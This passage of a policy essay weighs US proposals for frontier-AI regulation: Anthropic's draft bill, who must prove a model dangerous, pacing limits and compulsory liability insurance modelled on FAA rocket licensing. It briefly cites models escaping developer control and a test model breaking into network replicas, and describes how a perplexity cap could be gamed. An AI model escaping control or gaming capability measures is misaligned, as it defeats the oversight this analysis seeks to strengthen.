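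Anthropic's draft is the narrowest. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), it would cover only dangers from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and only if they involved more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. The developer could pay its own evaluators, as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. The evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) praises the draft's provisions on security and on models that escape containment. But the draft sets no standards for evaluators and would never let Commerce write any. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects evaluators to compete by offering the least bothersome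 audit at the lowest price, much as credit rating agencies allegedly did.

State law matters most if Congress gets its bill wrong, because California can add whatever is missing as long as federal law sets only a minimum. If federal law overrides state law, everyone has to wait for Congress to act again. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have overridden the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, but the December version leaves stronger state laws in place. Anthropic moved toward overriding state law. Quartz (2026) reported that in June the company said state rules should stay unless Congress passed something at least as rigorous as the company's own proposal. Anthropic's October draft, however, would have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. After criticism, Anthropic called the wording on state law "not precise enough"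 and promised to revise it.

The draft would also require much less than Anthropic's chief executive has proposed. In November, in the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and a government power to block risky training. He also proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, had said in October that some of the company's ideas on pacing were too new to put into legislative language. Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that a draft bill shows lawmakers what a company would settle for. That seems right, since a legislator who wants Anthropic's support now knows how little might be enough to get it.

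### Who has to prove what

Suppose a model's test results are ambiguous. It broke into 3 of 40 replicas of a power company's network, two of them after a tester gave it a hint. The developer then added safeguards, and 1,000 attempts to get past them failed. One evaluator thinks attackers would gain little from the model, while another thinks 1,000 attempts are far too few to tell. Their estimates of the chance that its release leads to an attack that causes $20 billion in damage range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 50.

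If the law bars release until the developer shows that the model is safe, the regulator asks the developer to rule out the attack, which 1,000 test runs without a failure can't do. The model stays off the market while the developer runs more tests or adds more safeguards, and it may still be unreleased three months later.

If the law allowed release unless the government proved an imminent catastrophic risk, as Anthropic's draft does, the Commerce Department would probably lose in court and the model would launch. Commerce would have evidence of three break-ins, two of them with help, but no suspect, target or date. The judge would owe no deference to Commerce or to the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, quoted by Hashim, notes that the draft doesn't tell the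 court to consider the harm of leaving the model on the market.

Which mistake is worse depends on the size of the possible loss. Say a three-month delay costs the developer and its customers $150 million and gives the developer enough time to remove the danger. The delay is worthwhile if the chance of the attack is above $150 million ÷ $20 billion, or about 1 in 133. The evaluators' range runs from well below that to well above it, so the tests can't settle the matter and the burden of proof decides it. With other losses, the same range would give a clear answer:

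| Possible loss | Delay is worthwhile above | With a chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 50 |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | About 1 in 7 | Launch |
| $20 billion | About 1 in 133 | Unclear |
| $1 trillion | About 1 in 6,700 | Wait |

The government should therefore need less proof to stop a model that might cause a larger loss. Anthropic's draft instead applies the same demanding test to a $1 billion accident and a pandemic. Much of the problem is the word "imminent", which suits a plot already under way. A model on sale to the public may be dangerous for months before anyone decides to misuse it.

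The burden of proof also affects how hard developers look for danger. A developer that must show its model is safe has a reason to pay for better tests, but if the government must show danger, the developer has a reason to skip tests that could produce evidence against it. Requiring developers to use evaluators reduces that problem, though not by much if they can hire the least thorough ones.

American law already puts the burden of proof on the company for some products and on the government for others. A drug company has to show that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it, whereas a dietary supplement can go on sale and the government has to prove that it is unsafe. The Food and Drug Administration proposed limits on supplements containing ephedra, a stimulant, in 1997 but did not ban them until 2004, after reports had linked ephedra to more than 100 deaths. The drug rule also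 leads to deaths, because some patients die while a good drug waits for approval, but these deaths are much harder to count.

Merger law offers a compromise. Large companies that plan to merge must notify the government and usually wait 30 days. Officials can extend the wait by asking for more documents, but they must go to court to stop the merger. An AI law could similarly impose an automatic hold of perhaps 60 days after any credible sign of serious danger. The developer could then release the model unless the government persuaded a judge to block it. For the model above, that would give evaluators two months to find out whether it can break into a network without hints. The government would still lose some cases it ought to win, so the law would have to let judges block a model without proof that a catastrophe is imminent.

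### The argument for a blocking power

The argument has five premises:

1. Some models could cause harm that no later payment would repair.
2. Tests can reveal warning signs before the harm occurs.
3. Developers won't always hold such models back by themselves.
4. A government would do more good than harm with the power.
5. The power would arrive in time to matter.

Few people in this debate deny that catastrophic harm is possible, but some would deal with it differently. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They call societal resilience, the ability to withstand an attack or accident, the most neglected defence against AI risks. Hospitals can improve resilience by keeping working backups, for example, and software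 companies by fixing flaws quickly.

Resilience has probably been neglected. Because downloadable models soon catch up, a government that only blocks a model postpones the problem. But the slowness of organisations protects society less well against attackers than against other kinds of disruption. A hospital might need two years to change how it works with AI, while a criminal gang can start using a new model the afternoon it is released. Resilience also takes time to build, and delaying a model can provide some of that time. The neglect therefore justifies spending more on defences, but it is only a weak argument against giving the government a power to block models.

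The weakness of current tests is a more serious objection. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims about AI still rely entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by vendors they choose. Even good tests can't prove that a catastrophe is acceptably unlikely, so the objection is strongest against licensing. A regulator under the MONITOR Act would have to approve models without proof of safety or approve hardly any, and in practice it would probably approve whatever passed a fixed list of checks. Stopping a model requires much less proof than approving one. The SAFE AI Act might also improve the evidence, since evaluators inside the company could choose their own tests.

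Developers sometimes hold back without a law requiring it, as Anthropic and OpenAI both did this year. But both companies' safety policies let them relax their own safeguards when a rival goes ahead without comparable ones. In September, Schiff's *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) welcomed the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies and argued that only legislation could make every company accept them. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a July statement asking the US government to support an international effort on tools for pacing automated AI development, according to the Office of Congressman Whitesides. A law would make the least difference at the most careful companies, and it can't bind developers abroad.

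### Can the government be trusted with it?

*AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", which is when companies steer regulation to serve themselves, for instance by supporting rules that only large firms can afford. A compliance cost of $30 million a year would be about 0.2 percent of the $13 billion in revenue that OpenAI projected for 2025, but 30 percent of the revenue of a start-up that earns $100 million.

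Lawmakers can deal with much of this by exempting small companies. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online commentary on the original FRONTIER Act, describes its three tiers. The bill required transparency reports and incident reports from any developer that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. It required a published safety framework and an annual audit only from companies with at least $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. The Office of Congressman Obernolte, who co-led that version, presented these thresholds as a way to spare smaller innovators unnecessary red tape. The thresholds don't help a well-funded newcomer trying to catch up with OpenAI, but a company that can spend $1 billion on AI can afford an annual audit.

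Capture can also make rules too weak, and the October draft is a better example of that than Amodei's plan is of the other kind. Anthropic's draft has lenient evaluators, no state laws and a blocking power that officials could hardly ever use, which is what a company would ask for if it wanted a law mainly for its own protection. Anthropic also had commercial reasons to care about regulation when it first called for a blocking power in June. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* points out that the company was preparing for its stock-market listing and fighting the Pentagon in court at the time. A blocking power may still be a good idea, but Congress shouldn't let the companies write the details.

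Anthropic also had reason to fear misuse of the power. After the secret June order, it would naturally want a judge to review the government's decisions. A better safeguard would let officials stop a model at once but require them to give written reasons and defend the order in court within, say, two weeks. A politically motivated block could then do damage for two weeks rather than six months. The Senate negotiators' draft includes part of this safeguard by letting a company challenge a block in federal court. The SAFE AI Act would likewise provide "due process" and limit its emergency authority to models that pose a serious and immediate danger, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

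The most common harm from the power would be delays to useful products. Suppose a regulator reviews 20 models a year and each review costs the developer and its customers $100 million. The reviews would cost $2 billion a year, so they would save money overall if they prevented a $50 billion catastrophe more than once every 25 years. Nobody knows whether they would. The government can reduce the cost by reviewing a model while the developer is still testing it and by exempting minor updates. An emergency power would cost much less than a licensing requirement, because regulators would never use it on most models.

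Hashim and colleagues consider timing the SAFE AI Act's biggest weakness. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately after enactment, but most of the other measures would start 18 months later. If the length of task that AI agents can finish keeps doubling every four months, it will grow about 23-fold in that time. Congress has not yet passed the bill, and if it doesn't do so by 3 January 2027, the bill will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. If the Act became law in June 2027, most of it would apply from December 2028.

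A new regulator needs time to hire evaluators and write standards, and hasty standards might be useless. But Congress could give evaluators access to the companies within a few months and leave the standards until later. Otherwise, for the first year and a half, the Secretary would have the power to halt a model but would depend largely on its developer for information about its dangers.

### Limits on the pace of progress

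A power to block a release does not stop a developer from using an unreleased model to build a stronger one. The SAFE AI Act would address this by letting the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office, set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", limit inputs such as computing power, and require a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

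Computing power is easier to measure than capability, but models could keep improving even if it were limited. If developers make their methods three times as efficient every year, a company using the same amount of computing power would progress as if it had tripled that amount each year. Amodei's waiting period has a similar difficulty, because someone has to decide when a new model is "much stronger" than the last one. A developer could release its improvements in small steps and argue that no single step was large enough to trigger the wait.

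At the end of November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI suggested a measure. They proposed that developers agree on a series of limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, and that nobody pass a limit without showing adequate safeguards. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that their suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. For *N* words, it is

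perplexity = (1 ÷ (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N))^(1/N)

where each *p* is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. If a model gives four successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/256 and the perplexity is 4. The model is then as uncertain as a person choosing among four equally likely words. Lower is better, so a limit would be a perplexity that developers agree not to go below until they have the right safeguards.

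Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Suppose a developer adjusts the model above to halve the probability of every likely word and spread the remainder thinly over the rest of the dictionary. Its perplexity rises from 4 to about 8, so it looks much weaker. But its first choice of word stays the same, so if it always uses that choice, its answers don't change.

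An inspector with access to the model could catch that trick. Kaplan's other objection, that a limit would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, is harder to answer. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and reward, can make it much better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting text. A developer that had reached the limit could therefore keep improving the model's other abilities.

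Kaplan may have a motive to object, since Anthropic competes with OpenAI and the limit would apply to Anthropic too, but his objections seem correct. Perplexity therefore can't be the only test of whether a developer may continue. It could still serve as an alarm, because it is easy to measure and a sudden fall would give evaluators reason to examine a model more closely. Evaluators would have to measure it themselves, on text the developer had never seen, and test the model's hacking and research skills separately.

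## Making permission to launch depend on proof of cover

Congress could also make insurance a condition of launching a model. A developer would need a licence, and to get one it would have to prove it could pay for the damage the model might cause. The United States already licenses commercial rockets this way, in a system that combines all four preconditions: risk analysis before launch, a record of failures, public money above the insured amount, and a regulator that can refuse permission.

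### How a rocket operator gets a licence

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses rockets as well as regulating aircraft. The Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Space Launch and Reentry Regulations* (2025) lists five parts of its licence review: safety, national policy, the payload, the environment and the operator's ability to pay. The steps for the last part are in eCFR's *Part 440—Financial Responsibility* (2006), a continuously updated online copy of the rules:

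1. The operator sends the FAA the rocket's route, its fuel, the ways it could fail, a probability for each, and the number of people at risk.
2. The FAA has 90 days to calculate the maximum probable loss, which is the largest loss it can reasonably expect from the launch.
3. The operator buys liability insurance for that amount or shows that it could pay in some other way.
4. The operator sends proof of insurance at least 30 days before the launch.

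The FAA defines "reasonably expect" with a number, and treats harm to outsiders more strictly than damage to the government's own property.

| | Harm to outsiders | Damage to government property |
|---|---|---|
| Losses the FAA counts | Those with at least a 1 in 10 million chance | Those with at least a 1 in 100,000 chance |
| Most the operator must insure | $500 million | $100 million |
| Who pays above the insured amount | The federal government may pay a further layer | The government bears the rest, barring wilful misconduct by the operator |

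Suppose a rocket has a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking up at the one point in its flight where debris could reach a town. The debris then has a 1 in 100 chance of hitting the town, and a hit has a 1 in 10 chance of causing 30 casualties. The combined chance is 1 in 10 million, which is just likely enough to count toward the insurance requirement. The FAA values a casualty at $3 million, so the loss is $90 million before any property damage. If no worse accident is as likely, the operator has to insure $90 million. An accident with 200 casualties and a 1 in 100 million chance would not raise that amount. If it happened, the insurer would pay $90 million of the $600 million loss, and the government might pay the other $510 million.

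The federal layer is $1.5 billion in 1989 dollars. *Commercial Space Launch Insurance* (2018), from GAO, the agency that audits the government for Congress, put it at $3.1 billion in 2017. As with the nuclear scheme, Congress has to provide the money. Under the current text in PolicyRisk's *Paying Claims Exceeding Liability Insurance and Financial Responsibility Requirements*, the layer covers only licences whose applications arrive by 30 September 2028. According to GAO, as of 2012 no outsider's claim had exceeded a launch company's insurance, so nobody knew how quickly Congress would pay.

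### What makes the calculation possible

There are too few launches for the FAA to measure a 1 in 10 million risk from experience. American companies carried out 217 commercial launches in 2025, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). By the 3/*n* rule, 217 launches without harm to an outsider would rule out only harm rates above about 1.4 percent per launch.

Past launches show how often rockets fail, which is the first number in the calculation. If 1 in 50 fails, a year of 217 launches should produce about four failures, enough for a rough estimate. Most of the other numbers come from physics, because engineers can calculate where fragments of a given weight will land. In 2016 the FAA adopted the insurance industry's method of simulating tens of thousands of accidents and recording how often losses reach each level.

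Some of the inputs are policy choices. Officials told GAO in 2021 that the value assigned to each casualty should rise to $5 million, which would increase the cover in the example from $90 million to $150 million. FAA's *Part 440 Financial Responsibility Aerospace Rulemaking Committee* (2024), a report by an advisory committee of launch companies, insurers and others, recommends keeping the value at $3 million. It also recommends counting only losses with at least a 1 in 1 million chance of occurring. Launch companies would then buy less insurance and the government would carry more of the risk. GAO asked the FAA in January 2018 to re-examine this threshold, but the rules still contained the old one in July 2026.

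### The same calculation for a frontier model

| Input | Rocket launch | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| What the policy covers | One flight on a planned route | Millions of uses, for as long as people can use the model |
| Failure rate | Launch records and mishap reports | Rates for some chatbot failures, hardly any for dangerous ones |
| How a failure causes harm | Simulated debris and explosions | Mostly expert estimates |
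| Who is exposed | People and buildings near the route | Customers, their customers, and anyone an attacker chooses |
| Cost of the harm | $3 million per casualty, plus property | Usable figures for injuries, data breaches and some power cuts |

The third row is the hardest to fill because an attacker with a capable model, unlike falling debris, might choose the target where it would do the most harm. Suppose experts estimate a 1 in 20 chance each year that criminals get past a model's safeguards and attack a power company, a 1 in 50 chance that such an attack succeeds, and a 1 in 100 chance that a successful attack causes $20 billion in damage. Multiplied together, these put the yearly chance of a $20 billion loss at 1 in 100,000, so under the FAA's threshold the developer would have to cover the full amount if there were no cap. But if each estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten in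 either direction, the true chance could be anywhere from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100 million. At the lower end, it would fall below the threshold, and the loss would not count toward the required cover.

The calculation is more realistic for ordinary losses, because testers can measure a chatbot's failure rate and insurers know roughly what many failures cost. But a developer can usually pay for those losses itself, so there is less reason to make its licence depend on proof of cover for them.

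Another difference is how long the cover must last. A rocket operator's policy for an orbital launch generally ends about 30 days after the flight, and the government may pay later claims from the first dollar. A frontier model could cause its worst damage a year after release. If the developer published the weights, the cover would have to last for as long as anyone kept a copy.

### Proposals for compulsory AI cover

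Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist whose research helped make modern AI possible, has called on governments to make AI developers carry liability insurance. In a 2024 paper on the nuclear precedent, Trout described a more detailed scheme. The developer alone would be liable, however careful it had been, for the harm from a "critical AI occurrence", an event that causes a catastrophic loss or easily could have. The liability would be capped, and the developer would have to insure it. Trout did not present the scheme as a substitute for regulation.

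In the 2025 article, Trout argues for the narrower insurance requirement described earlier, which is at least $2 billion of catastrophe cover from an insurer that the developer doesn't own outright. He rejects a "broad, shallow and permissive" requirement. Stetler's proposal would also make insurance compulsory.

None of the five federal proposals in the previous section appears to require proof of cover. The draft SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for some harm to third parties, but liability doesn't guarantee that they can pay. California already requires proof of cover for one use of AI. Companies that test self-driving cars on public roads there must show $5 million in insurance, a bond or self-insurance. That is a much easier case because insurers have decades of data on what car crashes cost.

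### When no insurer will sell

If a licence requires insurance that nobody sells, the requirement is effectively a ban. CSIS describes how the United States and its European allies deliberately used this effect against Iran in 2012. Nearly all major oil ports admit only tankers with liability insurance, so when sanctions cut off insurance for ships carrying Iranian oil, the ships could not unload and Iran's exports collapsed. A law that required $2 billion of catastrophe cover for AI could have the same effect by accident, since Trout expects insurers to sell very little above $500 million.

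American space law avoids this because the U.S. Code's *National and Commercial Space Programs* never requires an operator to buy more insurance than the world market offers at a reasonable cost. The advisory committee reports that the required amount is often about $100 million, and thinks the industry as a whole probably could not obtain $300–400 million per operator.

Applied to AI, this exception could make the requirement almost meaningless. Suppose the law requires $2 billion of cover but insurers offer only $300 million at a reasonable price. The developer could buy $300 million and launch. If insurers withdrew altogether, perhaps because a new model seemed too dangerous to cover, the required amount would fall to zero.

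Congress could instead let developers make up the difference with their own money. A company as rich as Google could easily set aside $1.7 billion, but a start-up worth $500 million would have to stay out of the market or find a richer partner. Self-insurance also removes the outside inspector, which is why Trout would restrict it. A mutual insurer or a compulsory pool is better because it creates the missing cover and keeps someone other than the developer financially exposed to the risk, but it would have to exist before the requirement took effect.

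A refusal to insure is poor evidence that a model is dangerous. An insurer may refuse because it has found a serious flaw, or because it has no staff who understand the model. A regulator should therefore treat a refusal as a reason to investigate, and make its own decision about the launch.

### Insurers as gatekeepers

CSIS calls insurance "The Regulator No One Elected" and accepts that the concern is legitimate. Insurers do not answer to voters and need not consider any public interest beyond their own losses. An insurer might refuse to cover a medical model that would save thousands of lives, because it would pay for the model's mistakes and earn nothing from the lives saved. CSIS replies that the alternative, detailed federal regulation, has often been politically impossible or obsolete by the time it passed.

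That reply works better for voluntary insurance than for compulsory insurance. Congress would have to pass a law to make cover compulsory, so the difficulty of passing laws is no reason to prefer insurers to a regulator.

The space rules handle this better by limiting what insurers decide. The FAA judges whether the rocket is safe enough and sets the amount of cover. Insurers decide only whether to sell and at what price. They can't reduce or cancel the cover early unless the FAA approves, even if the operator stops paying the premium. If the operator breaks a condition of the policy, the insurer must still protect the other insured parties, including the government and contractors.

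These terms make victims more likely to be paid, but they weaken the insurer's influence over safety. If an AI developer switches off its monitoring and the insurer can't cancel the policy, the insurer can only object or charge more at renewal. The regulator would therefore need its own power to suspend the licence, as the FAA has.

Giving the decision to a public body doesn't guarantee openness either. The FAA committee asked for full access to the reports behind the loss calculations and was refused without explanation. An AI regulator would have better reasons for secrecy, since its calculations might reveal how to attack a model. But developers would at least need to know which inputs raised their required cover.

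### Setting an amount without good tests

Supporters of compulsory cover hope it will lead insurers to pay for better tests, because insurers want to know what they are insuring. But a regulator that copied the FAA would need good tests before it could set the amount of cover required.

Congress can avoid the circularity by writing the amount of cover into the law, as states did for car insurance. Trout's $2 billion is also a fixed amount. Congress could require it without anyone estimating a model's maximum probable loss, just as states require drivers to carry insurance without calculating the worst crash each driver might cause.

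With a fixed amount, cautious and reckless developers would need the same cover, so only lower premiums could reward caution, and insurers can't yet set premiums accurately for catastrophes. The amount would also go out of date. Congress could require the regulator to review it every year, but the FAA's slow review of its own threshold suggests that Congress would also need to set a deadline.

### Which comes first?

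CSIS would start with incident data because it believes that pricing depends on the data and that its other recommendations depend on pricing. It would introduce its federal backstop later, in stages.

Trout and colleagues think many parts of an insurance system have to develop together, because each is of little use without the others. Few companies adopt a safety standard until insurers charge lower premiums to those that meet it. Insurers hesitate to lower premiums until claims show that certified companies have fewer losses, and there are few claims to study until insurers have sold many policies. Trout and colleagues call this a cold-start problem and want the industry to coordinate. Compulsory cover could also solve it by guaranteeing buyers, although companies like Trout's employer would gain customers as a result.

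Others would legislate control first. The emergency halting power in the draft SAFE AI Act, for example, would not depend on incident data or an insurance market. Schwarcz and Wolff also prefer direct requirements to relying on insurers.

The history of spaceflight supports this last group. Congress created the launch licence in 1984 and added the present system of calculated cover and shared losses in 1988, a year before the first licensed launch. The simulations came in 2016, and by 2023 the FAA had licensed roughly 676 launches and re-entries. But the government had been launching its own rockets since the 1950s, so officials in 1988 already knew a good deal about how rockets fail. An AI regulator would start with much less evidence of how AI systems fail and would probably set its first cover requirements badly.

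That is a good reason to begin collecting incident reports now, as CSIS proposes, but a much weaker reason to delay creating a power to stop launches. An official who has just watched a model break into a power company's test network doesn't need to know the right premium to stop its launch. However, if the law doesn't also require developers to carry insurance, the victims of a disaster caused by an approved model can collect only what the developer owns and whatever insurance it chose to buy.
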